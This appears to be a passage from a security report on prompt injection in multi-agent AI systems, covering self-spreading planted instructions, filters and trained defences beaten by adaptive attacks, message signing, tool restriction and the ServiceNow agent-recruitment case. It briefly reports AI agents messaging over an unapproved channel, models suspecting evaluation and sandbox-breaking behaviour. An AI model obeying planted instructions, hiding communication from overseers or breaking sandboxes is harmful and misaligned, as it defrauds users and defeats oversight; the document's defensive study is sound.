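Later work supports the finding by Peigné et al. that safeguards can make agents worse at working together. In the game from *Trust Between AI Agents*, the agent that never came to trust anyone lost every scenario in which something went wrong, and penalties for indecision caused 99 percent of its deaths. A game that punishes hesitation will reward trust, and a payment system can usually wait longer. But *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points to a similar trade-off. It set the level of trust between agents and found that higher levels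 led them to disclose more than they should. Higher trust also improves task success, according to the summary of this line of work in *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026).

### How an obeyed message spreads

A planted instruction can spread beyond the first agent that obeys it if it also tells the agent to copy it into the next message. Every agent that obeys such a self-replicating instruction exposes another. In the office assistant, the reader would copy the text into its report, and the orchestrator would copy it into an order to the payer. The payer might then include it in a payment confirmation, which the supplier's assistant would read.

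Lee and Tiwari showed in *Prompt Infection* (2024) that agents can copy a malicious instruction to one another. Lupinacci and colleagues discuss that work and list data theft, fraud and system-wide disruption among the risks. They add that more powerful models carried out the attacks more effectively. This is plausible, since an agent has to copy the instruction accurately while doing its other work.

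In the same year, Gu and colleagues used an image instead of text in *Agent Smith*. They put one altered image into the memory of a simulated agent and let the agents chat in random pairs, in populations of up to a million. The image spread to almost all of them without further action by the attacker. The spread is fast because the number of infected agents doubles every round if each one infects one new partner, and so passes a million after 20 rounds. The models used in these experiments are now outdated, and few real systems let a million agents chat at random.

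The same arithmetic applies to smaller systems. Suppose that n agents read each infected agent's message, and that each reader obeys and copies the instruction with probability p. Each infected agent then infects n times p others on average. With three readers and a probability of 20 percent, that is 0.6, and the outbreak will probably die out. At 50 percent it is 1.5, and the outbreak can grow until it runs out of new agents to infect. On a message board with 100 readers, the outbreak can grow if p is above 1 percent. A low success rate per message may therefore be tolerable in a short chain of agents but dangerous on a shared board. The Calabria headline figure can't be used as p because it isn't a rate per attempt.

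Mao and colleagues more recently studied one step of the process, using orchestrators that included GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. They measured whether an orchestrator acts on a compromised sub-agent's response, not whether the response copies itself. When another sub-agent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrators still acted on it in 72 percent of cases on average. That average covers a fairly small part of the benchmark, since the researchers list only 760 of 27,826 runs in which the risky agent kept its influence after a contradiction.

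Having more honest agents than compromised ones wasn't enough to ensure a safe outcome. When orchestrators had to consult all four sub-agents, a safer response was available in 84 percent of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25 percent. If an orchestrator passed the risky response on in its next order, it would expose more agents, even though most of those it had consulted were working for the user.

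Infected text can also stay in an agent's memory, as in Trail of Bits' delayed attack. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions. A system that passes a single-session test may therefore still carry infected text into a later session.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test exchanged messages over a channel that nobody had approved, so developers can't draw trust boundaries only around the channels they designed.

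## Filters and training that try to make models ignore planted instructions

A developer could try to make the office assistant's models better at ignoring planted instructions without changing the assistant's design. They might scan text before a model reads it, mark the passages that came from outside, or train the model to give some sources more weight than others. These methods leave instructions and data in a single stream of tokens, so they work only as well as a detector or the model can tell the two apart. The best of them stop nearly every attack in published tests, but they stop far fewer when the attacker has studied the defence.

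### Scanning text before the model reads it

A detector is a separate program that classifies text as safe or as a likely attack. If it flags a likely attack, the system withholds the text or refuses the request. PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are small language models trained on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. Google sells a proprietary detector called Model Armor.

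Detectors work only if attacks look different from ordinary text. A thief's invoice announcing a new bank account looks like an honest one, so a detector that flagged every such notice would flag the honest ones too.

Other detectors look for an attack's effect on a model. Data Sentinel instructs a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the suspect text, and flags the text if the model doesn't repeat the word. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the outside material probably caused it. Both methods assume that a planted instruction has the same effect during the check as during the real task.

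In *What Guides the Agent*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a model's attention weights, which govern how much each part of the input contributes to the output, to find the passage that steered a tool call. Ordinary code then checks whether the source of that passage had the authority to order the call. On two published collections of attacks, this detector caught 93.4 percent of unauthorised calls and raised false alarms on 6.7 percent of legitimate ones. Where attacks are rare, most alarms would be false. If one in 1,000 tool calls were an attack, the detector would probably catch it but would also stop about 67 legitimate calls.

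### Marking outside text

Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues published in 2024, uses markers to separate trusted text from outside text and tells the model how to treat each. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text so the model keeps following the request. In the office, the reader's prompt would contain the employee's request, then the invoice between markers, then perhaps the request again.

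Markers work only if attackers can't forge them and the model follows them every time. Ordinary code can prevent forgery by deleting any markers from incoming content, but it can't guarantee that the model will follow them.

### Training a model to rank its sources

Developers can also try to train models to ignore planted instructions. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ranked the developer's system prompt above the user's messages, and those above tool results. They trained a model on examples in which instructions from different levels conflict and the answer follows only the higher-ranked one. If a user asks for a summary of a web page and the page tells the model to send an email, the model should write the summary without sending the email.

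StruQ, which Chen and colleagues published in the same year, has only two levels. Reserved tokens divide the prompt into an instruction field and a data field, and ordinary code removes those tokens from outside text. The training examples include instructions planted in the data field, with answers that ignore them. SecAlign keeps the two fields but trains the model on pairs of answers, making it more likely to give the one that follows the real instruction and less likely to give the one that follows the planted instruction. Meta SecAlign is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained this way.

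StruQ resembles a prepared database query because code decides which field each piece of text goes into. But a database never runs text in a placeholder, whereas a StruQ model has only learned from examples not to follow instructions in the data field. That training has to work on any text an attacker might write, including kinds the examples didn't cover.

Ranking also settles only conflicts between instructions. The statement that a supplier has changed banks is not an instruction, so a model could rank its sources perfectly and still pass on the thief's account number.

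### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, including all those above except the instruction hierarchy and the attention-based detector. Ten address prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, address jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden output.

For most of the twelve defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence and refined using feedback from the system, and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. Meta SecAlign's reported attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2 percent, and the adaptive attack raised it to 96 percent. Data Sentinel was originally reported to miss almost no attacks, but the adaptive attack got past it every time.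 StruQ also failed every time, though there the attacker only had to make the model print a chosen phrase.

For seven of the defences, the researchers compared a fixed attack text with an automated search that could try up to 800 texts in each of 80 scenarios. The search used the agent's responses to improve the next text. If the defence was a detector, it also used the detector's alarm and confidence score. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

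| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |

MELON and PIGuard stopped the fixed attack every time, yet the search beat them in most scenarios. Spotlighting hardly helped even against the fixed attack. The paper's main text gives success rates as low as 1 percent for fixed attacks on Spotlighting, but that figure appears to come from tests on Meta SecAlign, a model already trained to resist such attacks.

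The two attack columns aren't directly comparable, because the fixed attack had one text per scenario, while the search succeeded if any of its texts worked. Part of the gap therefore comes from extra attempts rather than from adaptation. But successful searches didn't usually need hundreds of attempts, with a median of 46 against PIGuard and 13 with no defence. Like PIGuard, training increased the number of attempts needed without preventing the attack. The search succeeded against the untrained Llama model in every scenario, after a median of 14 attempts, and against Meta SecAlign in 96 percent of scenarios, after a median of 37.

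The search succeeded less often against GPT-5 Mini than against the other models, with a success rate of 75 percent without an added defence and 47 percent with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would have beaten this model too.

More than 500 people also attacked five of the defences in a contest with $20,000 in prizes, and they beat every challenge. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69 percent of them. The best individual to attempt all 29 succeeded in 75 percent.

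The success rate per attempt was much lower than these totals. With MELON, it fell from 11.1 to 0.4 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning on, and also fell for four of the other five model settings. With Spotlighting or PromptGuard, it rose more often than it fell. This is weak evidence that either defence helps attackers, because participants chose where to spend their effort and the more skilled ones may have concentrated on particular challenges.

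The automated search could see the detector's confidence score, which most attackers can't, such as someone who emails a company an invoice containing planted instructions. But an attacker can practise on a copy of an open detector or subscribe to the same commercial product, so a developer shouldn't rely on attackers not knowing how the detector responds.

### Why fixed tests overstate a filter's strength

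A fixed test measures how a defence handles a sample of attacks that people wrote earlier, usually against other models. Developers often train their defences on similar texts, so a good score may only mean that the defence has learned to recognise that kind of text. After a few failures, an attacker drops the kinds of text that the defence catches and keeps the kinds that get through, even if those were rare or absent in the test.

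A test's results also depend on which models its attacks originally beat. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) took successful attacks from the Gray Swan contest and tried them on other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5, so Opus 4.5 would have had a perfect score on a test made from them. But the same collection included 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, and these worked on each of the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time.

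Even an accurate success rate can mislead if the attacker can try again. Suppose a filter stops 99 percent of attempts and the attacker makes 500 independent ones. The chance that the filter stops them all is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 percent, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 99.3 percent. The attacker's chance of success passes 50 percent at the 69th attempt. A filter that stops 99.9 percent would still have a 39 percent chance of letting at least one of the 500 through. To keep that risk below 1 percent, it would have to stop about 99.998 percent of attempts. The thief could also spread the attempts across 500 companies that use the same filter, sending each a differently worded invoice.

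Real attempts aren't independent, and measured success rates climb more slowly than this arithmetic predicts. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface. A single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 200 would almost certainly have succeeded, but the measured rate was 78.6 percent, or 57.1 percent with added safeguards. Some scenarios probably resist almost every planted text. The arithmetic can also underestimate success, because an attacker who learns from failures has a better chance on later attempts.

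### What filters and newer models contribute

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful as part of a larger defence because they are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Most of the planted text that Khodayari and colleagues found on the public web was mass-produced, the kind detectors should handle best. Marking and training also leave an agent free to change its plan when something unexpected happens. Detectors preserve less of this flexibility than their supporters suggest. In the Gemini results, Protect AI and PIGuard roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

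Developers have since reported better results from their own safeguards. Anthropic tested its browser extension against an adaptive attacker and measured an attack success rate of 8.0 percent for Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6 percent with older safeguards and 1.4 percent with improved ones. VentureBeat reports that when Opus 4.8 was writing code, 7.03 percent of single attack attempts succeeded without safeguards and 2.09 percent succeeded with them.

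Safeguards therefore cut successful attacks by a factor of about three to six in these tests. If filters and models failed independently, a filter that stops 99 percent of attempts would cut successful attacks by a factor of 100. The benefit is probably smaller in practice because the model is also more likely to follow instructions that look ordinary enough to pass the filter.

Some newer models resist planted instructions much better without any filter. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's July 2026 results on a Gray Swan benchmark that allows the attacker up to 15 attempts.

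| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

The rate for Opus 5 on a single attempt was 0.2 percent. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it includes.

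This is real progress, but it is uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol did barely better than GPT-5.5, and Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant link between a model's general ability and its resistance. They attribute the differences more to each developer's training methods. Results also depend on the test. None of the fixed attacks that Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted from AgentDojo succeeded against GPT-5.5, but about one in five attacks on the Gray Swan benchmark did.

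The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3 percent. Anthropic, which makes Opus 5, published these figures itself, including the comparison with competitors.

Newer models may make such tests harder to interpret. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

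An attack success rate of 0.2 percent per attempt may be low enough for an assistant that drafts email replies, since a person reads each draft before sending it. At that rate, 10,000 hostile messages would produce about 20 successful attacks, which is too many if each one can empty a bank account.

### When another agent has rewritten the text

In most of these tests, a single agent reads the attacker's own words, but the orchestrator and the payer in the office see only what another agent has written.

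Rewriting can help the defence because some attacks depend on exact wording or layout, which a summary may destroy. But a summary won't remove a claim that seems relevant to the task, such as a change of bank, and will probably restate it in calm, ordinary prose. Nasr and colleagues found that many of the texts that evaded detectors already looked ordinary, and that detectors couldn't flag them without many more false alarms. A paraphrase by a trustworthy agent is likely to be even harder to detect.

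Marking works badly on reports that also contain legitimate requests. If the developer marks the reader's reports as outside text, the orchestrator should ignore the legitimate requests too, but if the reports are left unmarked, the thief's claim reaches the orchestrator as trusted text.

The instruction hierarchy can even help the thief. The payer usually receives the orchestrator's order in the position that training reserves for the user, so it gives the thief's account number the same priority as a user's instruction. Gao and colleagues' detector would trace the payment to the orchestrator, which does have the authority to order payments.

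The payer might still refuse an order that looks harmful, but an order to pay a supplier's invoice doesn't look harmful. Refusing harmful orders is also a different skill from resisting injection. Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 reports that the model resisted injection well but refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the same evaluation. That evaluation left out the safeguards Anthropic uses in its products.

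Chu argues that a control at one layer of an agent system cannot detect an attack at another. A scanner on incoming mail, for example, never examines the order that the orchestrator writes to the payer. The developer could put a detector at every handover, but a detector that misses the claim in the invoice may well miss it again in the summary, and each extra check can block legitimate work. At the 6.7 percent false alarm rate that Gao and colleagues measured, a job that passes through five independent checks would have a 29 percent chance of setting off at least one false alarm.

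Even a perfect reading of the payer's order wouldn't reveal that the account number came from a stranger. Designs that label data or fix a plan before any agent reads the mail don't rely on recognising an attack in the text.

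## Signing, checking and restricting at every handover

Developers can also put controls outside the models, in the code that delivers messages and runs tools. AWS's *Design principles* tell developers to treat messages between agents as untrusted input, just like text from users. OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes insecure communication between agents in its top ten for agentic applications.

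*Beyond Single-Model Injection* reports that signing messages, checking their content, restricting each agent's tools and watching for unusual traffic together cut the attack success rate in a six-agent system from 31.2 to 4.2 percent. But none of these controls can confirm that a new account number belongs to the supplier.

### Fourteen routes into six agents

The six agents analyse financial documents. An orchestrator assigns the work to agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. The attacker can plant text in what the agents read but doesn't control any agent, and an attack succeeds if an agent acts outside its permitted scope. The researchers wrote 50 texts for each of 14 routes, in these groups:

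- **User input (three routes).** The text overrides the orchestrator's instructions, imitates a system message or redefines the task.
- **Tool results (four).** The text arrives in a document, a reply from an outside service, a changed data format or a tool's description.
- **Messages between agents (four).** One agent's output contains instructions for the next, imitates a system message, is long enough to push out the receiver's own instructions, or requests work from an agent outside the planned chain.
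- **Coordination (three).** The text makes the orchestrator send tasks to the wrong agent, combine results wrongly or keep running when it should stop.

Poisoned documents worked most often, in 48 percent of attempts. The table gives the average success rate for each group. In every row, the agents had written instructions to reject unauthorised requests.

| Added control | User input | Tool results | Messages between agents | Coordination |
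|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signing with provenance | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Sanitising | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools restricted by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

The published claims for three of the controls each cover the type of attack that the control reduced most. Signing cut attacks through messages between agents by 91 percent, sanitising cut attacks through tool results by 78 percent, and anomaly detection "caught" 84 percent of attacks on coordination. That last figure is the relative drop in the attack success rate, from 28 to 4.5 percent. The researchers also report that restricting tools eliminated privilege escalation, in which an agent uses powers outside its role, but they give no separate rate for escalation before the restriction.

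Some of the numbers are inconsistent. The rates in the last row average 3.2 percent when weighted by the number of routes, not 4.2. A rate of 2.8 percent across four routes with 50 attempts each would mean 5.6 successes, so the researchers must have run more trials or averaged them in a way they don't explain. Sanitising also had no effect on messages between agents, which is odd because the sanitiser checked those messages and limited their length.

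The researchers adapted their attacks only to the weakest defence, the written instructions. They revised texts that failed against those instructions, then used the resulting set unchanged against the four controls. They acknowledge that an attacker who studied the controls might do better. The workshop slides list a success rate above 85 percent for adaptive attackers among the results, but that figure comes from a review of other studies.

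Rudrendu Kumar Paul and Sourav Nandy presented *Beyond Single-Model Injection* at AIWILD, a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. Workshops usually review papers less strictly than the main conference. The study covers one system run on three models from 2024, and it reports the highest rate among the three. The 67 percent of agents it found vulnerable were four out of six. The results are reasonable evidence that the controls stop different attacks and work better together, but the 4.2 percent figure may not hold for other systems.

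### What a signature proves

To sign a message, the sender's software uses a private key to compute a signature from the text. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, and verification fails if even one character has changed. A valid signature therefore proves that a holder of the private key signed exactly this message. The signed text also needs a time limit and a number that the receiver accepts only once, so that an attacker can't resend an old order.

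In the office assistant, signatures would stop an outsider on the company's network from posing as the orchestrator or changing an account number on its way to the payer. The thief does neither, so every message would carry a valid signature, and the payer would receive an order from the orchestrator containing the thief's account number.

This makes the 91 percent reduction hard to explain. The attacker in the study doesn't control the agents, so the harmful messages come from genuine agents deceived by planted text. The researchers argue that planted instructions can't forge a signature, but a deceived agent would validly sign its own messages. Perhaps some test messages arrived unsigned, or the provenance record exposed their origin. The control as described quarantines only unsigned messages, so developers shouldn't expect a similar reduction when the sender has been deceived.

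Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested that situation in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*. They replaced a reviewing agent with a compromised routine that held the signing key and approved everything. When the system required only a signed token, it carried out every unsafe action, just as it did with no protection, because a signature shows where an approval came from and not whether the action is permitted. The system carried out none of the unsafe actions when it checked each one against a separate policy.

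The comparison used one run of 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe. In further tests with both checks on, a short handwritten list of permitted actions and resources worked as well as a policy taken from the answer key. But the same group wrote the list and the tasks, so the result shows that code can enforce a good policy but doesn't show that writing one is easy. For example, a list that allowed the payer to "pay suppliers" would let the thief's order through.

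Requiring several signatures makes forgery harder. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, use the example of a $100 expense claim that nobody has approved. An attacker needs to compromise one signer if the rule requires one signature, and two if it requires two out of three. The researchers call this minimum number of compromised signers the authority cut. They derive it by assuming that the signers' keys are independent and that honest signers don't endorse unsupported claims.

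Two agents that rely on the same invoice don't meet the assumption that their mistakes are independent. Suppose a planted sentence fools each agent 10 percent of the time. If their mistakes were independent, it would fool both 1 percent of the time. If any sentence that fools one also fools the other, the rate stays at 10 percent and the second signature adds nothing. To be useful, the second signer needs a different source of information, such as the supplier's existing record.

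Ordinary code should verify signatures, whoever signs them, rather than the model that receives the message. Zhu and colleagues gave models requests whose proof of authorisation was invalid. Nemotron 3 Super and Llama 4 Maverick still asked to go ahead in 52.1 and 54.2 percent of trials respectively, compared with 0.8 percent for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude Sonnet 5. Code in front of the tool necessarily rejected all of these requests, since it refused any action without a valid proof.

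Telling a model that a message is authenticated may even make it too trusting. In another of their tests, adding authenticated approval made Claude and Nemotron choose the protected action 33 to 42 percentage points more often when the claim was false. The rate rose about as much when the claim was true, so the models became more willing to act but no better at judging the claim. A later test that showed only the sender's identity did not consistently have this effect. *Prompt Infection* (2024) also found that tagging messages wasn't enough by itself to stop malicious instructions from spreading between agents.

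### Evidence for a claim

A receiver could ask for evidence as well as a signature. Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, proposes that each claim in a message come with records from a log that the sending agent can't write to. If an agent claims that a manager approved a refund, for example, it must attach the logged approval. The receiver's software classifies each claim as proven, unproven or failed, and never treats a claim as proven on the agent's word alone.

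Ghosh tested this on 926 messages, of which 712 contained lies. A receiver using plain A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, accepted all 712. Models of six deployed protocols accepted between 504 and 712, and the new protocol accepted 10. In all 10, the evidence was genuine but out of date, such as a record of a software test that passed before someone changed the code. The comparison favors the new protocol because Ghosh designed both it and the benchmark, and the older protocols aren't meant to verify what a sender claims to have done.

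In the office, such a log could prove that an employee approved a payment to a particular account. It could also prove that the reader opened the invoice, but this wouldn't help, because the invoice does contain the thief's account number. The company still needs evidence about the account from another source.

### Checking the form of a message

The sanitiser in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* checks each message against a schema, a fixed description of the fields a message may contain and the kind of value each field accepts. It also rejects messages that are too long and runs a small classifier that looks for instructions. The classifier shares the weaknesses of other content filters, but the schema check doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

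The reader's reports could have a schema with four fields: a supplier number, an amount, a due date and an account number. The code would reject a sentence asking the orchestrator to mail out the customer list, because it wouldn't fit in any of the fields. But the code would accept the thief's account number, even if it verified the check digits that many account numbers include, because those only reveal mistyped numbers and the thief's number is real.

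A schema could be more effective against the false error reports that led orchestrators to run an attacker's code. The reader could report problems only by choosing from a short list of codes, such as "file missing" or "password needed", with no space for a suggested fix. An attacker could still cause a false "file missing" report, but couldn't write the orchestrator's next step. But the reader couldn't describe a problem the developer hadn't anticipated, and if the developer added a "comments" field for such problems, attackers could use it too.

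The study's controls add little delay. Signing takes 3 milliseconds per message and sanitising takes 12, which adds 225 milliseconds to a 15-message job that would otherwise take about 4.8 seconds. False alarms matter more, because the classifier wrongly flags 2.3 percent of harmless messages and the chance of at least one false alarm grows with every handover.

Removing suspicious text can also make a system more useful. When Safin and colleagues put a fake approval into a retrieved document, the reviewing agent became so suspicious that it blocked 49.1 percent of legitimate tasks. An extra call to the same model, which removed such claims before the review, cut this to 7.4 percent. But without the fake approval to warn it, the reviewer approved 4.2 percent of the unsafe tasks, up from none. The separate policy check stopped those actions, so the researchers could use the filter to let more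 legitimate tasks through without relying on it for security.

### Restricting tools and watching traffic

Restricting each agent's tools by role enforces least privilege in code. In the six-agent study, a gateway in front of the tools lets each agent call only those on a fixed list for its role, so the retrieval agent can't run code even if an attacker controls it completely. In guidance reported in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, consider default-deny, which refuses any tool call that no rule allows, the most important design choice for securing agents.

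This is the most reliable of the four controls because its effect doesn't depend on what the attacker writes. It is also limited, because an attacker may only need an agent to do its normal job. With tools restricted, attacks through messages between agents still succeeded 31 percent of the time. In the office, the control keeps the reader away from the bank account, but the payer's job is to make payments, so the order to pay the thief is within its role. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions the agent is authorised to take there.

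Rules for the payer therefore have to cover the values in a request as well as the tool, for instance by limiting how much it can pay and to which accounts. Even then, a check on one request can miss a problem that builds up over several requests. *EAIR* (2026) gives the example of a support agent and a customer-retention agent that each pay a customer compensation. Both payments are within the rules, but their total exceeds the company's cap. To prevent this, the code has to keep a running total across both agents.

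Anomaly detection looks for such patterns across messages. The detector in the six-agent study has a map of which agents normally communicate, and it flags unexpected recipients, unusual volumes and steps in the wrong order. It would probably flag messages sent directly from the reader to the payer. The thief's order takes the usual route from reader to orchestrator to payer, in a normal week and for a normal amount. Only the account number is unusual. To catch that, the detector would have to compare the number with past payments, and the same check would raise an alarm when a supplier honestly changed banks.

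A detector also has to work before the action happens. The one in the study runs alongside the agents without holding up their messages, which saves time, but the money could be gone before it raises an alert. It also needs reliable data on normal activity. The specialists from AWS and SANS recommend collecting at least 30 days of data before tuning the detection rules. If an attacker is already active during that month, the detector may learn to treat the attack as normal.

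### At most two out of three

Another approach is to avoid giving one agent all the capabilities an attacker needs. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. The untrusted content can carry an instruction to find the private data and send it to the attacker. Willison doesn't think filters make this combination safe, because catching 95 percent of attacks isn't good enough in web security.

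Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this to harmful actions as well as stolen data. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

Meta illustrates the choice with an email assistant. It could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes the untrusted input. It could work in a test environment with no private data. Or it could read everything but send messages only to trusted recipients, unless a person approves the draft. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires supervision, such as human approval.

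The rule is easy to apply because a developer can count properties without predicting what an attacker will write. However, how well it prevents serious harm depends on what counts as sensitive access. An agent that reads the web and posts on a company's public account may hold no private data, but a planted instruction could still make it publish something damaging. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, aimed at the most serious consequences of prompt injection, not as proof that an agent is safe.

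Each office agent passes when checked separately, because it has only two of the three properties. The reader handles untrusted mail, some of it private, but can't send anything outside the company. The payer has access to the bank account and can move money, but never opens the mail. The theft still works because the orchestrator relays the thief's account number from the reader to the payer. Once the payer acts on text from an invoice, it is also processing untrusted input, so it has all three properties.

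Starting a new session doesn't solve this. Meta defines a new session as one with a fresh context window, so the model starts without the text it read before. Each sub-agent usually starts with a fresh context too, but if its first message includes content from an outsider, the new context is no more trustworthy than the old one.

Willison (2025) describes an attack that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated on Antigravity, Google's programming tool. A poisoned web page could make the main agent collect passwords and code from a user's workspace, then have a browser sub-agent send them out by visiting a malicious site. Taking the browser away from the main agent wouldn't have helped, since that agent could ask another one to use a browser.

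Giving each agent fewer powers doesn't reduce the group's powers if the agents obey each other. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that agents tend to assume someone has approved the requests they receive. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) adds that a sub-agent may have different tools from its caller, so delegation can let the caller do more unless explicit rules prevent it.

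A developer should instead apply the rule to every group of agents connected by messages. If outside text can reach an agent with sensitive access, and that agent can act or pass data to another that can, the group has all three properties. This would still be true if the office assistant were split into ten agents instead of three. The developer then has to break one of the connections or require approval before an agent acts.

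Meta's options for the email assistant suggest fixes for the office. Accepting invoices only from known senders would remove some untrusted input, but a thief who had broken into a supplier's mailbox would still get through. Taking away the payer's access to the bank account would make it useless. The practical choice is to require an employee's approval for payments to any account not already on file.

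That approval can fail too, and Meta gives the example of a user who blindly confirms a warning. If the approval screen shows only the orchestrator's message that a supplier has changed banks, the employee has no more information than the payer had. The employee should check by phoning the supplier on the number already on file, because the thief may also have put a new phone number on the invoice.

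## Whose authority an agent uses when another agent asks

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run their help desks. Its Now Assist product adds AI agents that sort and update support tickets. In 2025 the security company AppOmni showed that someone with almost no rights in a company's system could use these agents to read a restricted ticket. The agents were working with an administrator's rights, so the attacker didn't have to defeat the access controls.

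### How a support ticket recruited a second agent

AppOmni's researcher, Aaron Costello, used two agents that ServiceNow supplies. One reads incident tickets and categorizes them. The other manages records and can read, create and update many kinds of tickets. Costello created an account that could file tickets but couldn't read other users' tickets, then used it to file a ticket with an instruction planted in the description.

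An administrator then asked the categorising agent to deal with the ticket. That agent couldn't carry out the planted instruction alone, so it passed the work to the record-managing agent, which opened a ticket the attacker wasn't allowed to see and copied its contents into the attacker's own ticket. In other tests, planted text led agents to make a malicious user an administrator and to email data out of the company. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on during all of these tests.

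Now Assist agents use the privileges of whoever started the interaction, unless someone configures them differently. The rights of the person who wrote the ticket play no part. The attack also depended on these settings:

- The language model had to support agent discovery, which lets the system find another agent for a job. Both of the models on offer supported it.
- The two agents had to be on the same team. Now Assist puts agents on one team by default when a company deploys them to the same chat assistant.
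- The record-managing agent had to be discoverable, which is the default for a newly published agent.
- The agents' tools had to run without a person's approval.

ServiceNow replied that the system works as intended (The Hacker News, 2025), and it updated its documentation to describe the risks more clearly. AppOmni, which sells a product that monitors these agents, published its demonstration without a success rate, so readers can't tell from it how often the attack would work. But ServiceNow's reply makes it hard to dismiss the behaviour as a bug that has since been patched. ServiceNow did patch a separate flaw in the same product family in October 2025 (CyberScoop).

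AppOmni recommends putting agents into small teams that each have one job, so that a deceived agent can recruit only harmless ones. This limits which tools an attacker can reach, but it doesn't change whose rights the agents use when they call those tools.

### Shared, borrowed and separate rights

The easiest approach to build is to give all the agents one service account, a login that belongs to software instead of a person. In the office assistant, the reader agent could then make payments, and the bank's records wouldn't show which agent had made them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, warns that shared credentials leave gaps in accountability, and that this matters most for financial transactions and health records.

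Giving agents the user's full rights, as Now Assist does, is nearly as easy. Microsoft notes that an agent running on a person's existing access token needs no new account and can start at any scale. The agent can't do more than the employee could, but an employee who pays invoices may also be able to read contracts or change the payroll. If the agent can't be told apart from the employee, the logs will also record whatever a thief gets it to do as the employee's actions.

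Giving each agent its own rights makes the logs clearer. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* describes this arrangement for an agent that works in shared Slack channels, where many people give it tasks and no single person's account would suit. An administrator sets up accounts for the agent and decides what it can reach from each channel. The agent's environment holds no credentials. According to Anthropic, a proxy outside that environment adds them to outgoing requests and blocks any request that matches no rule.

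A planted instruction can still make the agent misuse its access, and so can a colleague's request. Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack* points out that the agent uses credentials configured by an administrator, no matter who tags it. Someone in the channel who can't open a customer database might get its contents by asking the agent. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, observes that an agent's identity shows who acted but not who authorised the action. Curity's *AI Agent Access Control* also criticises the design for encouraging broad, lasting permissions instead of granting access just before the agent needs it, though Curity sells access-control software and has an interest in the comparison.

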